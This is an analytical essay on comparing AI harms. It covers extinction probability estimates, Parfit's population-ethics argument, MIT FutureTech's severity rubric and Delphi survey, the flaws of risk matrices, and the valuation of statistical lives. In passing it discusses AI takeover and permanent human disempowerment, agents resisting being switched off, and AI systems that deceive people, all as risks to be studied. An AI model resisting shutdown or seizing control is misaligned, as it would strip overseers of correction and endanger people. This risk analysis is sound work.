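Human extinction has never happened, so we can't estimate its probability from past frequency, but there is indirect evidence about natural causes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now, and geologists can estimate how often such events occur. *Homo sapiens* has also survived for about 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be $0.99^{3000}$, less than one in ten trillion, so the natural risk is probably much lower than 1% a century. This evidence doesn't help us estimate the risk from AI, which has existed for less than a century and has only recently been able to do much.

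A probability of extinction from AI is a degree of belief. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two statements are consistent. Humanity's survival wouldn't show whether the estimate was right, because forecasts of 10% and 0.01% both make survival likely, and after extinction nobody would be left to check. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and it's unclear how much of that skill carries over to this one.

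The numbers in the AI Impacts results should not be taken literally. Researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two events are nearly the same, but the answers are 56 years apart. People whose dates depend this much on wording are unlikely to have a precise probability of extinction in mind. Their answers on extinction also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The models probably picked this up from published polls, so it adds no independent support.

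The estimates still show that many people who work on AI take extinction seriously, which is a reason to investigate it. They are more useful for comparing scenarios than for measuring the absolute risk. The 2026 panel's median risk for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A forecaster who is too gloomy about everything will probably be too gloomy in both scenarios, so some of the error cancels out in the comparison. But it would be a mistake to treat 3% and 6% as different findings.

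### The case that the probability is negligible

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. A virus that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 820,000 people alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argues that human extinction would be hard to bring about. RAND examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious interference with the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could do great damage if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and decision-making power. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND found extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause, and pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear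 war.

Making the virus would also be hard. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that "otherwise, drug design would be very easy". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objects more broadly that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction include few details anyone could test.

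These objections are strongest against weapons, because a virus doesn't search for survivors and a terrorist group eventually runs out of money or members. They are weaker against loss of control. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that whoever controls a population can make some of its members kill the rest, and that a system in permanent control would not need to hurry. But this assumes that the system has already taken over, which is most of what sceptics doubt.

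Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones, because nobody can test an estimate of 0.01% or 10%. Researchers can test some of the steps that could lead to extinction, such as whether agents resist being switched off or whether an amateur with a chatbot can make a virus. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is a reason not to call the risk negligible just because the scenarios sound strange, but it doesn't support any particular estimate.

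### Parfit's three outcomes

The Second World War killed roughly 80 million people. Extinction would kill about a hundred times as many. Even counting only people now alive, none of the other four harms comes close. People who knew extinction was coming would lose more than their remaining years. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do, from cancer research to building libraries, would seem pointless to them if nobody were going to live after them.

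Derek Parfit thought that even this leaves out most of the loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99% or the one between 99% and 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, and surveys of the public largely confirm this. He believed that the second was very much greater.

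With today's population, the 99% war kills 8.118 billion people, and killing the rest adds only 82 million deaths. Parfit's reason was that the survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so the last 82 million deaths would also prevent nearly all of human history. Let $F$ be the number of people who would live later if civilisation recovered, $q$ the chance that it does recover after the 99% war, and $w$ the weight of one lost future life compared with one death today. The last step is bigger if

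$$82\text{ million} + q\,w\,F > 8.118\text{ billion}$$

or, after subtracting, if $qwF$ is more than about 8 billion. Most of the philosophical dispute is about $F$ and $w$.

#### How many people would there be?

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for a century, that makes $10^{16}$ lives, over a million for every person now alive. On the totalist view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, assuming future lives are as good as today's. Bostrom's figures for a humanity that spreads into space are vastly higher. Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020) but doesn't rely on totalism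 alone. He also appeals to what we owe past generations, who handed down a project they couldn't finish.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that these totals are far too large, because they assume humanity will survive long enough to reach them. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he considers a world where every century is worth $v$ and has the same chance $r$ of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then

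$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^t v = \frac{1-r}{r}\,v$$

If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. At about 13 billion births a century, close to the present rate, $F$ is 52 billion rather than $10^{16}$. This argument is most a problem for the people most alarmed about extinction, because a higher $r$ means fewer future people. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century.

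The argument also limits what one century's safety work can achieve. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, the chance of survival rises by $fr$. The future is worth $v/r$ if we survive, so the gain is $fv$. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half of one century's value, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

Ord would reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two and learns to manage its technology, $r$ could fall almost to zero and the future could again be enormous. Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a steep and lasting fall. He also argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that the largest estimates neglect how populations change, since people may choose to have few children even when there is room for more. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's $10^{16}$, which is based on a population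 smaller than today's.

Parfit's judgement doesn't depend on trillions of lives. Even with Thorstad's 52 billion, the last step is bigger if $qw$ is more than about 15%. A totalist who gives 82 million survivors a one in five chance of rebuilding should therefore agree with Parfit.

#### Do people who are never born lose anything?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In 1973, Jan Narveson described this as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If a couple decide not to have a child, no child misses out. By the same reasoning, people who never exist because of extinction lose nothing, so $w$ is zero and the war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than the war that kills 99%.

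This seems right about the couple, but it has a serious difficulty that Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose that a permanent tyranny begins in 2040. It changes who meets whom and when they have children, so by 2200 it rules people who would never have been born in a free world. If their lives are bleak but still worth living, the tyranny is not worse for any of them than never existing. A strict person-affecting view then implies that it harms nobody alive in 2200, which is hard to believe.

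Totalism also has difficulties. It treats the absence of a happy life as just as bad as a death that deprives someone of the same amount of happiness, yet hardly anyone mourns the children other people chose not to have. It also implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called repugnant. Many people will settle on a weight between 0 and 1, or think that losing all art, science and knowledge is bad regardless of who would have enjoyed them. Neither position gives an exact value for $w$.

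### Permanent catastrophes short of extinction

An existential catastrophe can leave people alive. Besides extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all real influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment needn't start with a disaster, and people might even stay rich. Governments and companies could hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody understood enough to take them back.

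How bad permanent collapse or disempowerment is compared with extinction depends heavily on how one values future people. A totalist who thinks nearly all value lies in a great future could consider permanent collapse almost as bad as extinction, and a tyranny that makes most lives miserable even worse, since extinction at least adds no suffering. Someone who counts only people now alive would consider extinction far worse than comfortable disempowerment, which kills nobody. The AI Impacts question combines extinction and disempowerment, so its 10% median could mostly reflect fear of death or mostly fear of losing control. Multiplying that figure by 8.2 billion therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of expected deaths.

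A permanent tyranny is also much less likely than a bad government. Experts on the 2026 panel gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, lost a war or gave an order that soldiers refused to carry out. Even if AI let rulers do without soldiers, a tyranny would be permanent only if AI also protected it from succession fights and foreign enemies for as long as humanity lasts.

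### Case 5 at three probabilities

Case 5 uses a 1% probability of extinction, which is well within the range of serious disagreement. LeCun estimates the probability at 0.01% at most, and Hubinger at 10% or more. The table gives expected losses at each probability, first for people now alive and then with future lives added at full weight.

| Chance within twenty years | Expected deaths, people now alive | With 52 billion future lives | With $10^{16}$ future lives |
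|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 6 million | 1 trillion |
| 1% | 82 million | 602 million | 100 trillion |
| 10% | 820 million | 6 billion | 1,000 trillion |

A 1% chance of extinction means about as many expected deaths as the Second World War caused, and a 10% chance means ten times as many. So even someone who gives no weight to unborn people can count extinction as an enormous expected harm. The economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on preventing extinction supports spending large sums even without counting future generations.

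If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, it matters much more how future people are counted. The 820,000 expected deaths among the living come to 41,000 a year, while road accidents kill more than a million people a year. If only the living count, an epidemic certain to kill a million people would be the greater expected harm. If even 52 billion future lives count fully, the expected harm from extinction would be six times as great as that from the epidemic, and with Bostrom's total it would be a million times as great. Some people who accept that total still refuse to let a tiny chance of a vast loss decide everything.

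## Rating all five on one scale of severity levels

A severity rubric is a table for sorting harms of several kinds into the same few levels. Each row is a level, each column is a kind of harm, and each cell describes how bad a harm of that kind must be to reach that level. Someone can then rate a data leak and a power cut as equally minor without putting a price on either.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed one of the broadest rubrics for rating AI harms. It has five severity levels and covers ten kinds of harm: injury and death, lost money, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, harmful content, discrimination, and harm to people's rights, to democracy and to privacy. The group adapted it from two earlier schemes. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of Georgetown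 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts harms by kind and separates tangible ones, such as injuries, from intangible ones, such as lost privacy. Simon Mylius's *Harm Severity Scales* (2024) provides graded levels for judging AI incidents.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Small leak of basic data at most |
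| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Leak affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Leak affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Leak affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
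| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

If something causes several kinds of harm, the rater uses the highest level that any of them reaches.

These levels suit single incidents. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases invented by a chatbot might cost a client $10,000, which counts as minor. But MIT FutureTech used the rubric to rate all the harm a risk might cause worldwide in five years. Almost every risk would cause more than $10,000 in losses on that scale, so the lowest levels are of little use for telling the risks apart. One expert gave "negligible" a probability of zero because unemployed software graduates had already lost more than that.

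### What the experts answered

Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used the rubric in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated 24 risks from a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 risks found in 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 were eligible to rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

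For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers, and they admit that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

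The table shows the five risks with the highest average level under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems gain abilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people, whether or not anyone misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
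|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. Mitigations lowered the average level of every risk by about half a step. Five risks still had a chance above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

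MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's co-author Neil Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison works well for a million deaths but poorly for a $100 billion loss, because an ordinary recession that cut American output by 1% would cost about $300 billion.

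Combining the 18 chances into one would also be a mistake. If each were 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%, if they were independent, but 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against adding up the chances.

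#### What worried them most

All 272 experts could also pick up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and the category that includes surveillance and censorship (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%.

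This list differs from the severity ranking. Surveillance and censorship ranked third as a concern but outside the top five by average severity level. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by level. People may choose a risk because it is in the news, or because they care about something the rubric doesn't capture, such as a slow loss of the ability to think for oneself. The different sets of respondents could also explain part of the gap.

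#### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to work on. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at a leading AI company. The experts disagreed most about what probability to give the catastrophic level, which is the figure most readers will remember.

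The response format may also have raised that figure. People who divide points among a fixed set of categories tend to put something in each, a habit psychologists call partition dependence. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves. The rubric has no column for it and the experts found it hard to rate, yet they apparently also gave it at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. One participant wondered how much bias people introduced by lowering their estimates by round numbers such as 5 or 10 points.

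The study also doesn't assess how well any particular measure would work, so it can't show where additional spending would do the most good.

### Finding the five harms among 24 risks

None of the five harms in this comparison has a category to itself.

| Harm | Closest category in the study | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 66 |
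| Copyright erosion | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 51 |
| Surveillance and censorship | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 96 |
| Human extinction | None; a possible outcome of AI misalignment (125 experts), dangerous capabilities (120), and weapons and cyberattacks (84) | – |

The job category is the closest match, though it also covers worse working conditions and the gap between rich and poor. The match for copyright is very loose, because the definition covers AI that reproduces human art, music, writing and code but leaves out permission and payment, and it also includes a decline in respect for human skill. One expert rated this category partly by deaths in self-driving car crashes, which are unrelated to copyright, because drivers who rely on the software are less attentive.

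Surveillance and censorship share a category with disinformation, which may be what most of the experts had in mind when they rated it. One based the rating on deaths linked to disinformation in the war in Ukraine, and another on damage to elections. A separate rating for face recognition can't be extracted from their answers. The study's category for loss of privacy covers AI systems that leak personal data or infer it without consent, but a camera network can work as intended without leaking any.

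Extinction is an outcome that many failures could cause, so it is not a category. In the rubric it appears only within the top level, as an "existential threat to humanity". The chance of a top-level outcome is therefore much higher than the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those tournaments counted only catastrophes with at least 800 million deaths.

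### Is unemployment more dangerous than misalignment?

With mitigations, inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance of catastrophe, and misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want, had a 9% chance. Someone could cite this as evidence that job loss is the more serious danger.

The two-point difference is probably too small to mean anything. Different experts rated the two risks, and the averages are imprecise. For false information, which 71 experts were eligible to rate, the 95% confidence interval around the 12.8% runs from 8.9 to 18.1%. Under business as usual, experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance, so its lower figure also depends on their confidence that ordinary precautions would work.

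The rubric matters more than the sampling error. One expert objected that if a million software engineers on $100,000 lost a year's work, the harm would count as "catastrophic" even in a future that was good for nearly everyone. This is the same sum as in case 1. At Goldman Sachs's later estimate of 25,000 jobs lost a month, losses of $100,000 per worker would reach $150 billion in five years in the United States alone. Many workers would lose less, but on these figures anyone who read the rubric literally should have given unemployment a far higher chance than 11%.

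Many experts presumably read it differently, because the same cell that starts at $100 billion also describes the harm as "economic collapse". A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output of over $100 trillion, which is too small to call a collapse. Suppose a tenth of the experts went by the dollar figure and answered 80%, while the rest went by the words and answered 3%. The average would be about 11%, even though no expert gave that answer. Each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk, without separating the ten kinds of harm, so we can't tell how much of the real 11% arose in this way.

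Misalignment can also reach the top level through financial losses, for example if faulty AI agents cause enormous business losses. But some of its outcomes are far worse than anything in the job category. Suppose only one in a hundred misalignment catastrophes is extinction. A 9% chance of catastrophe then includes a 0.09% chance of 8.2 billion deaths, or 7.4 million expected deaths. Suppose also that every unemployment catastrophe costs $1 trillion. An 11% chance of that is an expected loss of $110 billion, which is equivalent to 11,000 deaths if each death is valued at $10 million. The expected harm from misalignment would then be more than 600 times larger, despite its lower chance of catastrophe.

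### The test cases on the rubric

| Case | Harm that decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job loss | $100 billion financial loss | 5 |
| 2. Copyright | $12.5 billion financial loss | Between 4 and 5 |
| 3. Surveillance | Loss of privacy for 10 million people | 4, possibly 5 |
| 4. Censorship | Restricted rights for 100 million people | 3 or 4 |
| 5. Extinction | 8.2 billion deaths | 5 |

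Job loss barely reaches the same level as extinction. If each worker in case 1 lost $99,000 instead of $100,000, the total would be $99 billion, which falls in a gap between the severe level, which ends at $10 billion, and the catastrophic level, which starts at $100 billion. The unpaid royalties in case 2 fall into the same gap, so a rater who rounds up would give them the same level as human extinction. The gap appeared during testing. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion, left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, and decided that a sixth level would make the survey too demanding. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

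Case 3 fits the severe level's "widespread surveillance", unless a rater thinks a city where cameras identify everyone amounts to a total surveillance state. Case 4 is harder to rate because the rubric has no column for the suppression of lawful speech, and its content column covers only harmful material that AI adds. In the human rights column, the number of people affected suggests level 4, but a chatbot that won't discuss the government is much less severe than the "near-total rights suppression" at the upper end of that level. A rater who focuses on what each person loses will probably choose level 3 or lower.

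The dollar levels don't account for how much each person loses. If everyone on Earth lost $12.20, the total would be $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe. The same total spread over a million workers would cost each of them $100,000. The rubric also has no rule for transfers, so case 1 rates at the top level even if customers gain every dollar that the workers lose.

### Deaths and dollars at the same level

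A rubric that puts a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level implies a price per death, even if its designers didn't intend one. The price at each level is the lowest financial loss divided by the lowest number of deaths.

| Level | Fewest deaths | Smallest financial loss | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
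| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Each death counts for a tenth as much at the catastrophic level as at the two levels below it. Under the original $10 billion threshold, it would have counted for $10,000. American agencies value each avoided death at more than $10 million when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Even at $10 million each, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the smallest financial loss at the catastrophic level. The rubric therefore exaggerates financial harms relative to deadly ones, which makes job loss and copyright erosion look more severe compared with extinction.

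The intangible harms have the same problem. An authoritarian takeover of a country is severe, so it ranks below a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across columns. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. One expert reasoned that if dominant companies drove a highly valued AI start-up out of business, investors could lose between $100 million and $10 billion. The expert called that loss severe, which is also the level for several hundred thousand deaths.

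The top level also includes both one million deaths and 8.2 billion, and raters cannot record the difference. In a comparison that includes extinction, this hides the largest difference between any two of the harms. It would matter little in a rubric for workplace accidents, where nothing comes near the upper end.

Rating an event only by the highest level it reaches also hides differences. If an AI system caused 900,000 deaths, $9 billion of property damage and a military coup, each harm would be rated severe, and so would the whole disaster. A financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths would be rated higher.

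### Why the average level misleads

The rubric is an ordinal scale. It puts the levels in order without measuring the distance between them, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Averaging them treats every step as equal. If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, the average is

$$\bar{k} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k\,k$$

A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm and a risk that is equally likely to cause level 1 or level 5 harm both have an average severity of 3. If we count only deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has at least 500,000 expected deaths.

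The study's results show the same problem. Misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information, yet false information made the top five by average level and misalignment didn't. Experts must have given misalignment more probability at the low levels than they gave false information, perhaps because they thought it would cause either very little harm or a great deal. Averaging makes such a risk look moderate. The top five averages are also within 0.05 of each other, so their order means very little.

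Case 5, extinction, has the lowest average level of the five, although it has 82 million expected deaths and the other four cases have none. It has a 1% chance of level 5 and, if nothing happens otherwise, a 99% chance of level 1, so its average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04. Case 1 is certain and averages 5, while surveillance averages at least 4. Saeri and colleagues call this average "expected severity", but it isn't a measure of severity, because severity should leave out likelihood. It isn't a measure of expected harm either, because that depends on the actual size of each outcome.

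### What a risk matrix can and cannot do

A risk matrix combines severity levels with likelihood. Its columns run from mild to severe and its rows from unlikely to likely. The colour of each cell shows its priority, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Companies and public agencies often use these matrices because they fit on one slide and require no arithmetic.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can't reliably meet even modest requirements. He defined a risk's true size as its probability multiplied by its severity, and required only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one.

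This rules out any matrix where a red cell and a green cell share an edge. Suppose both cells cover harms of 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the colour changes from green to red at a probability of 20%. A 19% chance of 1,000 deaths is then green and a 21% chance of 100 deaths is red, although the first has 190 expected deaths and the second has 21. The same problem arises at any edge between red and green, because two risks on either side can have almost the same probability and very different severities, or almost the same severity and very different probabilities.

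Cox also showed that no cell in the bottom row can be red. The lowest band of probabilities goes down to zero, so every cell in that row includes some risks with almost no expected harm, less than that of some risks in green cells. If the lowest band is 0 to 20%, extinction (case 5) falls in the bottom row and can't be red, no matter how many people would die. If the designer breaks the rule and colours the cell red anyway, a one-in-a-billion chance of a million deaths is also red, even though its expected harm is a thousandth of a death.

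A matrix can even be worse than guessing. Suppose probability and severity are each measured from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk is low if it falls in the lower half on both, medium if it is in the upper half on one, and high if it is in the upper half on both. Suppose also that worse harms are rarer, so that probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with a severity of 0.375 then has a probability of 0.375, so it is rated low, and its expected harm (probability times severity) is 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, so it is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low risk, so using the matrix to rank one of each would always give the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

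That example is contrived, but AI harms also tend to be less likely the worse they are. Cox's proofs assume that risk should be measured by multiplying probability by severity. People who give severity more weight than probability, as human rights assessors often do, can reject that assumption, but they still have to explain why two very different risks belong in the same cell.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity &amp; Concern* includes a chart that resembles a matrix, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. It plots each risk as a point, so it avoids the problems with cells. But expected severity already includes likelihood, so likelihood affects a risk's position on both axes. The page also describes one set of bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but the experts divided points among all five levels. The 21.5% for dangerous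 capabilities is therefore the average probability they gave that level, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe.

### Is a coarse scale better than none?

People who use rubrics can reasonably reply that working without a shared scale is worse, because experts still rank harms but each has a private idea of what "severe" means that nobody can check. Saeri and colleagues say they needed some rubric to compare such different harms and used the best one they could find. They tested it on six people who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. Most of the faults described above are easy to find because the thresholds are published.

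A coarse scale is also good enough when the differences are large. Even if we misjudge the value of a death by a factor of ten, we will still rank a million deaths above a $50,000 fraud. Rubrics are therefore useful for sorting a long list of harms into those that need serious study and those that don't. They can also help compare the same risk under two policies. If an expert takes "catastrophic" to mean a $100 billion loss in both scenarios, the drop from one estimate to the other is still some indication of how much that expert thinks the policies would help.

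The defence is weaker for a ranking of the worst harms. Random errors would partly cancel out across 272 people, but a threshold that favours financial losses pushes many of them in the same direction. In this comparison, the rubric's errors are largest at the top level, which is where people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction disagree. A tie there should count as missing information, not as a finding that the two harms are equally bad.

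### Repairing the scale

Several of these faults are easy to fix. The levels should have no gaps, each should cover the same ratio, and there should be enough levels at the top to separate a disaster from human extinction. The death and dollar thresholds for each level should match at an exchange rate that the designer states. The scale below uses $10 million per death, and each level from 2 to 5 covers a hundredfold range.

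| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 | Under $100 million |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 3 | 1,000 to 100,000 | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| 4 | 100,000 to 10 million | $1 trillion to $100 trillion |
| 5 | 10 million to 1 billion | $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion |
| 6 | Over 1 billion | Over $10,000 trillion |

Cases 1 and 2 are now both at level 3, and extinction is at level 6. No purely financial loss could reach level 6, because the loss would have to exceed all the wealth in the world. The order of these three cases doesn't depend much on the exchange rate between dollars and deaths. At $1 million per death, case 1 would equal 100,000 deaths and move up to level 4, still two levels below extinction.

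The new scale still puts job loss and copyright erosion at the same level, although the loss in case 1 is eight times as large. Any scale with wide levels will produce ties like this, so a rater should write the estimated loss next to the level.

Likelihood should be reported separately from the severity level. Case 5 would then be rated "level 6, 1% within twenty years" and case 1 "level 3, certain", which is far more informative than averages of 1.04 and 5. A survey can still ask experts to divide 100 points among the levels, but it should report the chance of reaching each level or worse. It should also publish both the median and the mean, so readers can see whether a few very high answers have raised the mean.

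Matching the intangible harms to deaths and dollars is much harder. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study where experts would try to agree on what belongs at each level. Researchers could ask them, for instance, how many deaths would be as bad as five years of constant face recognition for 10 million people. Some would give a number and others would refuse, and the proportion who refused would be worth publishing too. Until someone does this, a rater can place cases 1, 2 and 5 on the new scale but has no defensible level for surveillance or censorship.

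## Converting harms into money and years of life

The repaired scale needed an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. A typical American figure is $10 million per death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure doesn't show what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, including their own.

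Of the 26 studies behind the agency's standard figure, 21 compared wages with risks. If a roofing job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and employers have to pay $1,000 more to fill it, the roofers are accepting $10 million per statistical life. Other studies ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk, and Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* describes the newer surveys as more credible than those available in 1997. Official values rise with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

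### Healthy years and satisfied years

The value of a statistical life is usually the same for a child and a 90-year-old. Health economists often count years instead. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A drug that gives someone ten more years at 70% of full health adds seven QALYs. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that Britain's health department uses £70,000 per QALY to appraise policies, while NICE, which decides what treatments the health service should fund, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. The committee also asks who defines quality of life, since the ratings often come from surveys or models and can miss things like dignity.

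Economists disagree about whether the value of a statistical life should depend on age. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling that value for children, the economist Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

QALYs can count harm that lost pay leaves out, such as the half a million years of life that displaced workers might lose in case 1. At £70,000 each and $1.30 to the pound, those years would add about $45 billion to the $100 billion. The true figure would be lower, because many of those years lie decades ahead and few people spend their last years in full health.

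Another unit, the wellbeing year or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* values it at £13,000. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of lost income, a loss worth £5,980 a year. For a million workers unemployed for a year, the total would be about £6 billion ($8 billion).

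That is far less than the implausible sums economists get by asking how much extra income would make up for unemployment. The Treasury instead set the low end of its price range to be as consistent as possible with the QALY, and based the high end on research into what people would pay for more satisfaction, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*. The Treasury also warns against adding QALYs and WELLBYs together for the same harm, because poor health makes people less satisfied and analysts could count it twice.

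### How much would it be worth paying to avoid extinction?

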